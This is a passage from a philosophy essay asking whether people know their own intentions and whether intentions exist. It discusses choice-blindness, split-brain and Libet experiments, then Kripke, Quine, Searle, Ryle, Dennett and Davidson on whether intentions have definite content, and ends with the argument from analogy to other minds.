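Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) tested whether people keep track of the choice itself. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, they showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Three times per participant, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed the swap immediately only 13% of the time, or 26% if we include those who said later that they had noticed something. The rest of the time, they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked earrings, but only the woman he had rejected was wearing them.

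Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness. People didn't notice the swap more often when the two faces were less alike, although unlimited time to choose raised detection to 36%. People's explanations for swapped faces were about as specific, confident and emotional as their explanations for faces they had chosen. A repeat with 80 people in 2006 found a similar detection rate, 27.5%. Vogel reports in a doctoral thesis that people still miss this kind of false feedback when the experimenter has warned them about it, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on trust in the experimenter.

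The participants were wrong about which face they had chosen, but they may not have been wrong about which face they preferred when they explained the choice. Being handed a photograph as their own choice might have changed their preference. Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, found that people who had accepted a swap were more likely to choose the face they had first rejected when they saw the pair again. If the man's preference had already changed when he talked about earrings, he was giving his reasons for a new preference and had misremembered only the old one.

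The swap is also easier to notice after a careful interview. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with 30 students. For one of the three swapped choices, the interviewer kept the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student relive the choice. She might ask what the student had looked at first and what happened next, but she never asked why the student had chosen that face. Students detected 20 of 25 swaps after these interviews and 16 of 48 without them.

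The interview had a large effect, but the figure of 80% includes many students who identified the swap only at the end of the experiment, some of them after hearing about the trick. Eight of the 25 noticed as soon as they turned the photograph over, compared with five of the 48 who had no interview. The interviewer also knew which photographs were swapped, which Petitmengin and colleagues defend by saying that she never suggested what a face looked like. More basically, noticing a swap requires remembering the chosen face, which someone can do very well without knowing what made it attractive. The study therefore shows that people can recover *what* they chose, which they often seem to have lost in Johansson's experiment, but not whether they can recover why they chose it.

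*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on voting intentions, which are more like a plan to post a letter than a preference between two faces is. Before a general election, the experimenters asked Swedish voters how they intended to vote and gave them a survey on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. They then secretly altered the survey answers to put each voter in the opposite camp. Voters noticed at most 22% of the alterations, and many argued for positions they had just rejected. When asked again about voting, up to 48% were willing to consider switching coalition. The result shows how easily intentions can change, but a voter who now says that she might vote for the other side may well be reporting her new intention correctly.

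### Intentions that may never have existed

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres connecting the brain's two hemispheres. In most people only the left hemisphere can speak, and each hemisphere receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field. The American neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga could therefore show these patients something that the speaking hemisphere didn't see. Peters describes a patient called Joe, whose right hemisphere received the instruction "walk". Joe got up and walked out of the van where the experiment took place. When someone asked why, he said at once that he wanted to go to the house for a Coke.

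Joe is perhaps the best example of a person who sincerely reports an intention that he didn't act on, but it isn't obvious that he acted without any intention. His right hemisphere apparently understood an instruction and carried it out. If someone with an intact brain had done that, we would say that he left because he intended to do as the experimenter asked. On this description, Joe was wrong about which intention he acted on. An eliminativist will say that the word merely triggered his leaving, but nothing in the experiment favours that description over the first.

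Carruthers suggests that everyone may be in Joe's position without knowing it. This inference is risky because Joe's surgery removed the route by which the speaking half of his brain would normally learn what the other half was doing. If Nichols and Stich are right that people have a mechanism that detects their intentions, cutting it off from an intention would leave a patient to guess, and he might guess as confidently as Joe did. So Joe's mistake is what we would expect if people with intact brains detect their intentions. It does show that people can make up an intention without noticing, which counts against any theory that denies this.

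Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley (1999), in *Apparent Mental Causation*, tried to produce a false sense of intention in people with intact brains. Each participant worked with a confederate posing as another student. Both rested their fingers on a board attached to a computer mouse and moved a cursor over a picture full of small objects, stopping every half minute or so. The participant then rated how much he had intended the stop, as opposed to letting it happen. On some trials the confederate forced the cursor to stop at a particular object, such as a swan, and the participant heard the word "swan" over headphones. The average rating was around 60 out of 100 when the word came five seconds or one second before the stop, and around 45 when it came half a minute before or a second after.

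Wegner and Wheatley conclude that people feel they have willed something when a matching thought comes just before it and they see no other cause. The timing effect fits this well. But a rating of 60 on a scale from letting something happen to intending it is only a weak claim to have intended it, and ratings of the unforced stops were also middling. The participant had agreed to stop the cursor every so often and had his fingers on the board, so he did intend to stop it somewhere. He misjudged how much he had contributed to stopping it at that particular spot. People may be just as unsure of their own part in other joint actions, such as carrying a sofa downstairs.

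Electrical stimulation of the brain can directly produce a feeling of intending to act. Michel Desmurget and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, studied seven patients who were awake during brain surgery. When the surgeon stimulated certain areas of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, patients reported wanting to move a hand, an arm or a foot, or to speak. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved, although their muscles showed no activity. When the surgeon stimulated the premotor cortex, further forward, the patients' limbs or mouths moved, but the patients denied that they had.

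The patients who thought they had moved were plainly wrong about what they had done. It is harder to say whether the others were wrong about wanting to move. The current may have caused a real urge, as it seems to have done in Fried's patients, in which case they reported the urge correctly and would have been mistaken only about its source. Or it may have caused the feeling of an urge without a real urge. To tell which, we would need to know whether the state would have led to movement in the ordinary way if nothing had stopped it. We can't learn that from observing seven patients during surgery. Even a real urge to lift an arm is not yet an intention to lift it, since the patient might decide not to.

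### When an intention begins

Benjamin Libet and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity*, asked five people to flex a hand whenever they felt like it. The participants watched a spot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds, and said after each movement where the spot had been when they first felt the wish to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow build-up of electrical activity before a voluntary movement. When people said they hadn't planned their movements, the build-up began about 550 milliseconds before the muscles became active, while the reported wish came about 200 milliseconds before. So the brain seemed to be preparing the movement about a third of a second before the person was aware of wanting to move.

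Chun Siong Soon and colleagues (2008), in *Unconscious Determinants of Free Decisions in the Human Brain*, found an even longer gap. Fourteen people chose freely whether to press a button with the left or the right hand while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers could predict the choice from patterns in the frontopolar cortex, behind the forehead, several seconds before people said they had made it. The predictions were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy is compatible with a slight early leaning that the person could still go against. People also find it hard to choose at random, and Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska (2012) could predict such choices about as well from people's previous choices alone.

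Aaron Schurger and colleagues (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, offer a different explanation of the readiness potential. They suppose that activity in the motor system rises and falls at random and that a movement begins when it crosses a threshold. If *x* is the level of activity, then over a short time Δ*t* it changes by

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*.

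Here *I* is a weak, steady push that comes from having agreed to move at some point, *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away, *ξ* is a random number and *c* sets the size of the random fluctuations. The push alone isn't enough to reach the threshold, so the exact moment of moving depends on chance.

The experimenters align their recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity that came before it. This selects times when activity happened to be climbing, so the average will slope upwards even if the brain did nothing special half a second earlier. Similarly, if we averaged a river's level over the week before each of fifty floods, we would see a smooth rise, but this would not show that each flood was already settled when the rise began.

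Schurger's team also tested a prediction of the model. They interrupted people who were waiting to move with a click that meant "move now". If activity was already high, it had less far to rise to reach the threshold, so the response should be quick. The fastest responses did follow a build-up like the start of a readiness potential, although nobody could have known when the click would come. This means that the early part of the readiness potential need not be an unconscious decision, though it doesn't prove that the potential is only averaged noise. If the decision comes when activity crosses the threshold, the gap between deciding and being aware of it may be very small.

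The reported times are doubtful as well. William Banks and Eve Isham (2009) played a beep shortly after people pressed a button, as if it marked the press. The later the beep came, the later people placed their decision to press, even though they had made it before the beep. Banks and Isham concluded, in the words of their title, that "We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act". Tomáš Dominik and colleagues (2017) found that people who had not yet practised timing their movements gave much the same time for the urge as for the movement. A 2021 meta-analysis by Moritz Braun and colleagues found a pattern of times broadly like Libet's, but only six studies measured the interval between the start of the brain activity and the reported intention, and the length of that interval was very uncertain.

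Even on Libet's own reading, the experiment concerns only an intention to move *now*. Before the first trial, his participants had agreed to flex a hand from time to time, and they remembered this throughout the session. The philosopher Alfred Mele calls an intention to do something later distal, and Libet didn't measure when his participants' distal intentions began. The woman's intention at five o'clock is distal too. If some brain process starts her arm towards the postbox a third of a second before she is aware of it, she has still intended for forty minutes to post the letter.

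### What children say they used to think

Gopnik (1993), in *How we know our minds*, draws a more general lesson from mistakes that young children make. In a well-known test, a child sees a sweet box, says there are sweets inside, then opens it and finds pencils. When the experimenter asks what they thought was in the box before they opened it, many three-year-olds say "pencils". They make the same mistake about other people, and expect a friend who has never looked inside to think the box holds pencils. At about four, children begin to get both questions right.

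Gopnik argues that if children could just observe what they think, they would learn to report their own false beliefs well before they could work out other people's. She concludes that they acquire a theory of how minds represent the world and apply it to both themselves and others. In her view, adults feel that they know their own beliefs directly because they have become so expert at using the theory, much as a chess master seems simply to see that a king is in danger. This resembles Sellars's story about Jones, except that each child has to arrive at the theory for herself.

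The test asks about a belief the child no longer has, which weakens the conclusion. A mechanism like the one Nichols and Stich describe reads what is in the Belief Box now, and by the time of the question a belief about pencils has replaced the child's belief about sweets. To answer correctly, she has to remember the old belief or work out what it must have been, and she might fail at either even if she can report what she thinks now. Gopnik and Virginia Slaughter (1991) also found that three-year-olds could usually say what they had just been pretending, did worst with past beliefs, and fell in between with desires and intentions. If a single new theory made all these reports possible, we would expect children to start making them at about the same time, although Gopnik can reply that children learn the theory in stages.

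If Gopnik is right, her evidence supports Churchland's claim that introspective judgments depend on a theory, but not his claim that the theory is false. She thinks children get better at describing minds at four, when they discover that people can have false beliefs.

### From frequent error to no intentions

To show that someone has misreported a state, an experimenter usually needs some idea of what the correct report would have been. This is a problem for an eliminativist who wants to argue that people are so often wrong about their intentions and reasons that they probably have no intentions. The table lists what each experiment puts in doubt and what its usual description assumes.

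| Experiment | What it puts in doubt | What the usual description takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Nisbett and Wilson's stockings | Whether the stated reason caused the choice | People were trying to pick the best pair |
| Johansson and Hall's swapped faces | What people chose, and why | They had preferred the other face |
| Gazzaniga's patient Joe | What he intended, and perhaps whether he intended anything | He understood an instruction |
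| Wegner and Wheatley's cursor | Whether the participant intended this stop | He had agreed to stop the cursor |
| Libet's and Soon's movements | When the intention began, and so whether it started the movement | People had agreed to move at some point |
| Desmurget's stimulation | Whether a felt intention requires a real one | Patients could tell wanting to move from moving |
| Gopnik's sweet box | What the child had believed | She had believed there were sweets inside |

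The right-hand column counts against a simple argument from error. Witnesses to a robbery often pick the wrong man from a line-up, but the police don't conclude that there was no robber. The column doesn't refute eliminativism, though. An eliminativist can redescribe most of the experiments without mentioning mental states, for example by saying that a man pointed at one photograph and later produced a string of words about another. She can also assume everyday psychology for the sake of argument without believing it. The experiments discredit some testimony in favour of intentions, but they don't prove that there are no intentions or weaken any other evidence for them.

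Errors about causes could still threaten intentions if they were so general that nothing people called an intention ever affected what they did, since nothing would then fit Bratman's description of one. The experiments fall far short of showing this, and other research is evidence against it. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests of whether it helps to decide in advance when and where to act, for instance by resolving to post a letter on reaching a certain corner. People who made such plans were considerably more likely to do what they had set out to do (an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations). An eliminativist can say that rehearsing the words changed people's brains in a way unrelated to the words' content, but she would then need to explain why the change so often leads to the action the words describe.

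### Feeling sure

A sceptic can make a stronger case by attacking step 1 alone. Joe presumably felt as sure about the Coke as the woman feels about the letter. If false reports feel exactly like true ones, the feeling can't show whether a particular report is true. Suppose 95 in 100 reports like the woman's are true. Then hers is 95% likely to be true, but she could have worked that out from the rate without consulting the feeling.

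The evidence suggests that the feelings are the same, but it is incomplete. Johansson's participants talked in much the same way about swapped and unswapped faces, but two people can use similar words and differ in how sure they feel. Morris and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as having good insight into their own minds were no more accurate about their choices than others, but those ratings reflect a general opinion of oneself, not how certain someone feels when making a single report. *Choice Blindness* (2011), a summary of the research on swapped choices, points out that the matter is hard to investigate because researchers can't take participants' reports at face value when they are studying the terms used in those reports.

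This argument is compatible with the woman knowing what she intends. She may have a reliable way of finding out that fails after split-brain surgery or when an experimenter secretly swaps one photograph for another, neither of which has happened to her. Nichols and Stich treat it as obvious that adults are generally right about their own mental states. The experiments hardly test this for plans like hers, since participants mostly explain something they have just done or report exactly when a sudden urge arose. Checking whether people post their letters wouldn't test it properly either, because people sometimes forget to do what they intended.

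The sceptic has shown that the woman can't defend step 1 by saying how certain it feels. To answer someone who doubts her report, she would need evidence that her colleague could offer just as well.

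## Whether an intention is an inner state with a definite content

Even if she finds such evidence and a doubter accepts that she intends to post the letter, it is still unclear what the argument has shown to exist. She might have a state inside her that is about posting the letter, just as she has a letter inside her bag. Or "she intends to post the letter" might be a true description of her as a whole, like "she is punctual", which nobody takes to name a part of her. If she does have an inner state, perhaps nothing makes it an intention to post the letter rather than to do something slightly different.

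### Plus and quus

The best-known attack on definite content is in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) by the American philosopher Saul Kripke. He presents it as an argument that struck him when he read Wittgenstein, without saying that he accepts it. Suppose that he has often added numbers, but never any as large as 57. Someone now asks him for 68 + 57, and he answers 125. A sceptic asks how he knows that this answer fits what he has always meant by "plus". Perhaps he meant *quus*, which works like this:

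*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57; otherwise *x* quus *y* = 5.

Every sum he has ever done fits quus as well as plus. If he meant quus, he should answer 5 in order to go on as before.

Nobody believes that he meant quus, but the sceptic challenges us to find the fact about him that makes it false. He might say that he learned to add by putting two heaps of marbles together and counting the result. But he has only counted smallish heaps, so perhaps by "count" he meant *quount*, which gives 5 whenever one of the original heaps had 57 or more marbles. Any further rule he cites will raise the same question. His inner experience doesn't help either. Even if he had a special feeling whenever he added, like a particular headache, it wouldn't settle whether he should say 125 or 5.

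A more promising answer is that he was always disposed to say 125 if anyone asked. Kripke objects that some numbers are so long that anyone would die before hearing them in full, so no one is disposed to add them. People are also disposed to make mistakes. A man who regularly forgets to carry when he adds long columns means plus and gets some sums wrong. If his dispositions determined what he meant, he would mean some other function and his answers would be right. For Kripke, an intention determines what someone *should* do to act in accordance with it, whereas a disposition determines only what he will do.

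Although the example concerns a word, the sceptic is directly attacking past intentions. We ordinarily suppose that when he learned to add, he formed an intention that settles the right answer to countless sums he has never considered. The sceptic says that nothing about him amounted to having that intention. Since today will be in the past tomorrow, the same argument applies to what he intends now.

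The woman's plan is open to the same attack. Suppose the council replaced the postbox on her corner this afternoon, and she has never used a box on the day it was installed. To *quost* a letter is to put it in a postbox if the box was there yesterday, and otherwise in the nearest litter bin. What fact about her at five o'clock made her intend to post the letter rather than quost it? She wasn't thinking about new boxes, and the words "must post that" and her picture of a red box fit both intentions. She would certainly never have used the bin, but that is a fact about her dispositions.

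Kripke argues that we can't answer the sceptic by saying that plus and posting are simpler. Simplicity can help someone choose between two guesses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact to guess at.

Crispin Wright gave a better reply in 1984, arguing that the sceptic unfairly asks for a fact from which one could work out what someone intended. As we ordinarily understand intentions, people know what they intend without working it out, and what they intend can cover cases they haven't thought of. So the woman can just answer that she intended to post the letter. Hossein Khani, in *Quine and First-Person Authority*, classes Wright as a non-reductionist, someone who thinks that facts about meaning are not made up of facts of other kinds. Kripke had considered an answer of this sort and thought it desperate, because it doesn't explain how a state of a finite mind could settle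 infinitely many cases.

Wright's reply does show that the sceptic has ruled out less than he seems to have. At most, the sceptic has shown that intentions do not consist of past behaviour, feelings and dispositions. But the reply relies on the woman's knowledge of what she intended, so it cannot persuade someone who doubts that there was anything definite for her to know.

Kripke, again on Wittgenstein's behalf, proposes that we stop looking for such a fact and ask when people are entitled to say that someone means plus. They are entitled to say it if his answers usually agree with theirs. Similarly, the woman's colleagues may say that she intends to post the letter as long as she goes on to do what they would call posting it, even though no fact about her considered alone makes it true that she intends to.

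### Quine's rabbits and Searle's reply

The American philosopher W. V. Quine had reached a related conclusion in 1960 by considering translation. In his example, a linguist is learning a language nobody has translated before. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit and a stage in a rabbit's life, so pointing can't show which of these the word refers to. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after deciding which native word means "same", and a different translation of that word can make a different translation of "gavagai" fit the same answers.

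In *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection*, Gregory imagines two linguists who have worked on opposite sides of a village, unaware of each other. They meet and spend an evening talking with the same native speaker, each using their own translation manual. Everyone enjoys the conversation. Afterwards, one linguist thinks it was about the speaker's religion and the other thinks it was about particle physics.

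Noam Chomsky objected that the indeterminacy of translation is nothing special, because every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence. As Hossein Khani explains, Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the point. Quine held that even all the physical facts wouldn't determine a correct translation, so there is no fact about which translation is correct. McGinn, in *Determinacy of Translation*, sides with Chomsky and says that people are no more likely to mean "undetached rabbit part" than newly observed electrons are to be positively charged. That is a good reason to think people mean "rabbit" if there is a fact about what they mean, but Quine denies that there is one.

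Quine thought this indeterminacy also affects a speaker's own language. Someone could translate English into the native language with one manual and back with the other. "I'm going to post this letter" might then become a remark about a stage in a letter's existence, and no fact would make this a wrong account of what the woman intends.

Searle, in *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (2010, first published in 1987), takes this result to refute the assumptions behind it. He points out that Quine starts from behaviourism about language, considering only the stimulation of nerve endings and people's dispositions to make sounds in response, with no thoughts in between. If that were all there was to meaning, Searle argues, there would be no difference *for me* between meaning a rabbit and meaning a rabbit stage. But I know from my own case that there is a difference, he says, so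 there must be more to meaning than behaviour. He adds that nobody could understand Quine's thesis without already grasping that "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" differ in meaning.

Critics say that Searle's appeal to introspection assumes what is at issue. Quine had said that in practice people take the words of their mother tongue at face value. Searle called this face value counterfeit if it suggests differences that behaviour doesn't contain. Gregory answers that only someone who already believes there is a genuine kind would call it counterfeit. He thinks that when Searle looks inward, he finds only his own readiness to translate "rabbit" as "rabbit".

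Davidson (2001) clarifies this reply with an example in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*. On the usual way of matching words with things, "Rome" refers to Rome and "is a city in Italy" applies to cities in Italy. On another, "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is true in exactly the same circumstances either way. A speaker will protest that she knows she means Rome and not some area to the south of it. Davidson agrees. In his view, she knows that she can't swap the two phrases in her own language, and since that holds on both ways of matching, there is nothing about her meaning that she fails to know.

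Gregory also complains that Searle should have set aside his belief in definite meaning while deriving the absurdity. This seems to ask too much. Someone who reduces a view to absurdity has to reason from its premises, but he can judge the conclusion by his own beliefs. If Quine's premises implied that nobody had ever been in pain, a critic with a toothache could reasonably cite it as evidence against them. Moreover, as *Objections to Quine* (2017), a set of lecture notes, points out, Quine's argument itself assumes from the start that there are no psychological meanings, so it can't establish this.

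Searle's opponents can explain what he knows about "rabbit" without definite meanings, whereas nobody can explain away a toothache in a comparable way. To refute them, he would have to show that he knows more than that the two phrases aren't interchangeable. His reply is weaker still against Kripke's sceptic, who does not start from behaviourism. Kripke lets the sceptic search a person's inner life as well as their behaviour, and says that even God could not find what the person meant by looking there.

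The two attacks also differ in how much they threaten the woman's plan. *Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014) explains that for Quine, a claim about what someone's word refers to is only a claim about how to match that word with one's own. The woman will go to the same box and do the same thing whether we describe her as intending to post a letter or a stage in a letter's life. The difference between posting and quosting matters more to her plan, because one of them would take her to the litter bin.

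### Ryle on dispositions

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, thought it was a mistake to look for hidden inner items. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he describes a visitor who has seen Oxford's colleges, libraries and playing fields and asks where the university is. The visitor thinks the university is another building, but it is the way everything he has seen is organised. Ryle thought that philosophers make a similar mistake when they look for a mind behind what people intelligently do. He also argued that inner acts of will can't be what makes actions voluntary. If pulling a trigger is voluntary only because an act of will came before it, then that act of will, if it was voluntary too, needed another before it, and so on.

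Ryle explained many mental states as dispositions. A brittle glass, for example, would break if someone struck it, even if nobody ever does. On a similar account of intending, the woman has her intention because she would look for a stamp if she had none, would refuse a lift that took her straight home, and would be annoyed to find the box sealed. She can therefore still have the intention during the quarter of an hour when she thinks only about an invoice, just as a glass is brittle even when nothing is happening to it.

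The account can't replace talk of minds with talk of behaviour, though. The woman refuses the lift only if she believes that it won't pass a postbox, and someone with the same intention but without that belief could accept. Describing what she would do therefore means mentioning her other mental states. Intending may still be a complicated disposition, but then Kripke's objection about mistakes applies. If she is tired, she may be disposed to walk straight past the postbox, though she doesn't intend to.

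Ryle's account of self-knowledge is harder to defend. He held that people find out about themselves the same way they find out about others, only with more opportunity. In a passage Davidson quotes, Ryle observes that a man's conversation startles his wife less than it did when she was his fiancée. Presumably it startles the man himself even less. Davidson accepts that there is no special way of knowing one's own mind, but thinks it obvious that people don't usually observe themselves to find out what they think. The woman told her colleague about the letter without first considering how she had been behaving.

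### Dennett on patterns

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett was more interested in how people use mental states to predict what others will do than in defining those states. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. An opponent taking the *physical stance* would trace the electrical currents through the machine. One taking the *design stance* would follow its program and assume that everything works properly. Both methods are too slow to be practical against a good program. The opponent does better to take the *intentional stance* and ask what the best move would be, given the machine's goals and information. We do the same when we predict that a mouse will go for the cheese if it sees a cat beside one hole and cheese beside another.

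In 1971 Dennett said that doubts about whether a computer *really* has beliefs were misplaced, because he claimed only that ascribing beliefs to it works. He later made a stronger claim. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online guide to his essay "True Believers", quotes him as saying that being reliably predictable by this method is all there is to being a true believer. The same would apply to having intentions.

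Dennett denies that this makes intentions depend on whoever is doing the predicting. He argues that the stance picks out a pattern that is there whether or not anyone notices it. He imagines Martians who can predict everything people do by calculating how the particles in people's bodies will move. Such a Martian could predict the woman's route, but might never notice that she would end up at a postbox whether she went by the high street, the canal or the park. Her colleague can predict that from a single remark. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if it lets someone describe the data more briefly than by listing every item, even if the description contains a few errors.

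Dennett separates this pattern in behaviour from a possible second pattern in the brain that would match it item by item. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes his warning that doubting the pattern in the brain does not mean doubting the one in behaviour. If he is right, it would still be true that the woman intends to post the letter even if neuroscientists found nothing like an intention in her brain. This greatly weakens the eliminativists' appeal to neuroscience.

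Davidson objects that patterns are abstract and can't cause anything, whereas beliefs and desires are states that have effects. Dennett compares beliefs and desires with centres of gravity, but Davidson points out that forces act on the things that have centres of gravity, not on the centres. Dennett could answer that a bookcase falls *because* its centre of gravity is no longer above its base, even though gravity pulls on the wood and the books. The woman would turn left because of her intention in much the same sense. Anyone who thinks of an intention as something that sets her in motion will find this answer too weak.

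Dennett and Davidson also disagree about how definite intentions are. Dennett thinks two people might ascribe quite different beliefs and desires to someone, and even predict different behaviour, without there being any fact about which ascription is right. Davidson replies that different predictions prove little, because people can agree on what someone thinks and wants and still disagree about what she will do next.

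### Original and derived intentionality

A shopping list is about butter because someone wrote it to remind himself to buy butter. Philosophers call this *derived* intentionality, because the list gets its meaning only from people. If the shopper's intention to buy butter is about butter without anyone having given it that meaning, it has *original* intentionality, which Searle prefers to call "intrinsic". Jafarov (2019), in *Intentionality and Perception*, explains that Searle credits only mental states with intrinsic intentionality, and regards them as biological features of the brain. Searle also recognises a third category, "as-if" intentionality, for cases where people merely talk as though something had a mental state, such as when they call a lawn thirsty. He uses these distinctions to argue against the claim that computers have minds.

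On Searle's view, the woman's intention is a state of her brain that is about posting the letter in its own right, whether or not it helps anyone predict what she will do. The main argument for such original intentionality is that meaning has to start somewhere. The list gets its meaning from the shopper's thoughts, but if those thoughts got their meaning from something else, and so on without end, nothing would have any meaning.

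Dennett argued in a 1987 essay that even human intentionality is not original. His example is a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. A coin of the right size and weight puts the machine into a certain state, and if a worthless metal disc does the same, the machine has made a mistake. Its owners then move it to Panama to accept quarter-balboas, which are the same size and weight. The same state now registers a quarter-balboa, and it is a mistake if an American quarter produces it. Nobody thinks there is a deeper fact about what the state means. Dennett argued that natural selection gave the states of human brains their functions, much as the owners gave the machine's state its function, so our intentionality is derived too.

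The obvious objection is that natural selection is not an agent and has no meaning to give. Dennett accepts this, and thinks that if minds evolved, meaning must have come from processes that were not about anything. This seems a fair answer to the argument that meaning has to start somewhere, since that argument assumes that meaning can come only from something that already has it. But a defender of original intentionality could agree with Dennett about evolution and still say that a state's meaning is original as long as no other mind assigned it. Dretske's account, which explains content in terms of history, would allow this.

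There is a more serious disagreement about how definite such meanings are. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly all the small dark things that flew past were flies, so selection may not have settled whether the state that makes a frog's tongue snap is about flies or about small dark things. Dennett holds that there is no deeper fact about what such states mean, and that people are no different in principle. Searle thinks people are different because he knows what he himself means, so this dispute depends on the same question as his dispute with Quine.

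### Davidson on why speakers know what they mean

Davidson accepts Quine's indeterminacy but denies that it makes mental states any less real. A box that weighs 8 pounds also weighs about 3.6 kilograms, and its weight is no less real for being described by two numbers. We use the numbers to keep track of how heavy things are, and they aren't inside the box. Davidson thinks we use sentences to keep track of thoughts in the same way. When the colleague says that the woman intends "to post a letter", he uses his own words to measure her state of mind, and someone else might use different words equally well.

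This comparison affects step 4 of the argument. Davidson holds that a belief can exist without any object besides the believer. Someone who believes something is in a certain state, but he thinks this no more requires an extra thing called a state than weighing 8 pounds requires an extra thing called a weight. If the same is true of intentions, "an intention exists" means only that somebody intends something. This is still an objective truth about that person. Davidson also thinks that every mental event is a physical event.

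Davidson also holds that what someone's thoughts are about depends partly on things outside her. A sunburn is a condition of the skin, but the same redness caused by a lamp would not be a sunburn. He imagines that lightning destroys him in a swamp and by chance turns a dead tree into an exact replica of him. The replica greets his friends and seems to write philosophy, but Davidson doubts that it means anything by its words, because it never learned them. By the same reasoning, a replica of the woman would walk to the postbox without at first intending to post a letter.

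If what she intends depends on her history, it may seem that she can't know what she intends without investigating that history. Davidson's answer begins with a case about belief. Suppose he says "Wagner died happy", and both he and a listener know that he holds this sentence true and that he knows what it means. Then he knows what he believes, but the listener may not, because the listener may have misunderstood the words.

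This explains the difference only if speakers generally do know what they mean. To show that they must, Davidson imagines two people with no common language who are trying to communicate. All the speaker can do is use her sounds consistently for things she thinks the other person can see. She may do this too badly for anyone to interpret her, but if someone can interpret her, her words generally mean what she uses them to mean, because there is no other standard she could be failing to meet. A listener has to work out what she means from clues and could get it wrong throughout. The speaker can slip up now and then, but it makes no sense to suppose that she is generally wrong about what her own words mean.

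Hossein Khani prefers an explanation from the English philosopher P. F. Strawson, who held that learning a word such as "believes" includes learning to apply it to others by watching them and to oneself without watching. On this account, someone who has to check her own behaviour before saying "I intend" has not mastered the word. Davidson thinks this only describes the difference between the two uses, without explaining why the word should mean the same in both. Hossein Khani replies that Quine needs only the description, because it doesn't require definite meanings.

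Davidson's explanation leaves out part of what step 1 requires. It explains how the woman knows what "I'm going to post a letter" means, but it assumes she knows that she holds the sentence true, so it doesn't explain how she can tell whether she intends to post the letter or merely wishes to. Davidson says intention is more complicated than belief. Whether someone intends to lock a door by turning a key depends on whether she wants to lock it, whether she believes that turning the key will do so, and whether these states led in the right way to her wanting to turn it. He thinks she has direct authority about the desire and the belief, but less about the connection between them. This agrees with the experiments, in which people were often wrong about what had caused their choices.

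### What the argument can rule out

All of these philosophers can accept that the woman knows that she intends to post the letter, but they would explain it differently.

| View | What makes "she intends to post the letter" true | What her knowledge of it consists in |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | A state of her brain that is about posting the letter in its own right | Awareness of what that state is about |
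| Ryle | What she is disposed to do | Noticing what she says and does, with more opportunity than others have |
| Dennett | A pattern in her behaviour that makes her predictable | Taking the intentional stance towards herself |
| Davidson | A state that others can correctly describe by interpreting her | Sincerely saying so and understanding her own words |
| Kripke's proposal | Nothing about her alone | Being entitled to say so because she goes on as others would |

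The argument from self-knowledge doesn't show which of the first four views is right, because on each of them step 3 is true and somebody therefore intends something. It counts against Ryle only if we add that she knows her intention without observing herself. That is plausible, but step 1 is only the claim that she knows her intention, however she knows it. To support Searle, we would have to add that what she knows about is an inner state with a content of its own. How things seem to her can't establish this, because she could correctly describe a real pattern in her behaviour without finding any such state when she looks inward.

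Kripke's sceptic denies that any fact about a person settles what she intended. If step 1 reports such a fact, he will reject it, and she can't refute him by repeating it. If "I intend to post the letter" is only something her colleagues entitle her to say, he can accept both the sentence and the conclusion that there are intentions. On Kripke's proposal, even a solitary castaway can count as following a rule, if we judge what he does by the standards we apply to one another.

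## From one's own intentions to other people's

So far the argument has established at most one intention, the woman's own. Step 5 uses the argument from analogy to extend the conclusion to everyone else. The woman sees the postbox across the road and crosses to it. A man holding an envelope stops on the same corner, looks at the box and crosses too. In her case, an intention to post a letter came between seeing the box and crossing the road. She sees him look at the box and cross as she did, so he probably had such an intention as well.

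John Stuart Mill gave the classic version in 1865. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* quotes him as saying that other people have bodies like his, which he knows in his own case to be the condition of having feelings, and that they show the outward signs that feelings cause in him. Mill thought of a change in the body, a feeling, and outward behaviour as three links in a chain. He observes all three in himself but only the first and last in other people. Because those two are joined as regularly in others as they are in him, he infers the same middle link. He compared this to Newton's inference that the force holding the planets in their orbits is the one that makes an apple fall. Newton had to show only that there was no need to suppose another force, not that no other force could do it.

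Bertrand Russell's version, in *Human Knowledge* (1948), goes from behaviour back to its mental cause. He knows that a certain thought or feeling makes him act in a certain way, such as saying "I'm thirsty", and he believes that nothing else does. When he hears another body say the words and isn't thirsty himself, he infers a thirst that he can't observe. He relies on the principle that if A turns out to be the cause of B whenever we can check, then A probably causes most Bs even when we can't.

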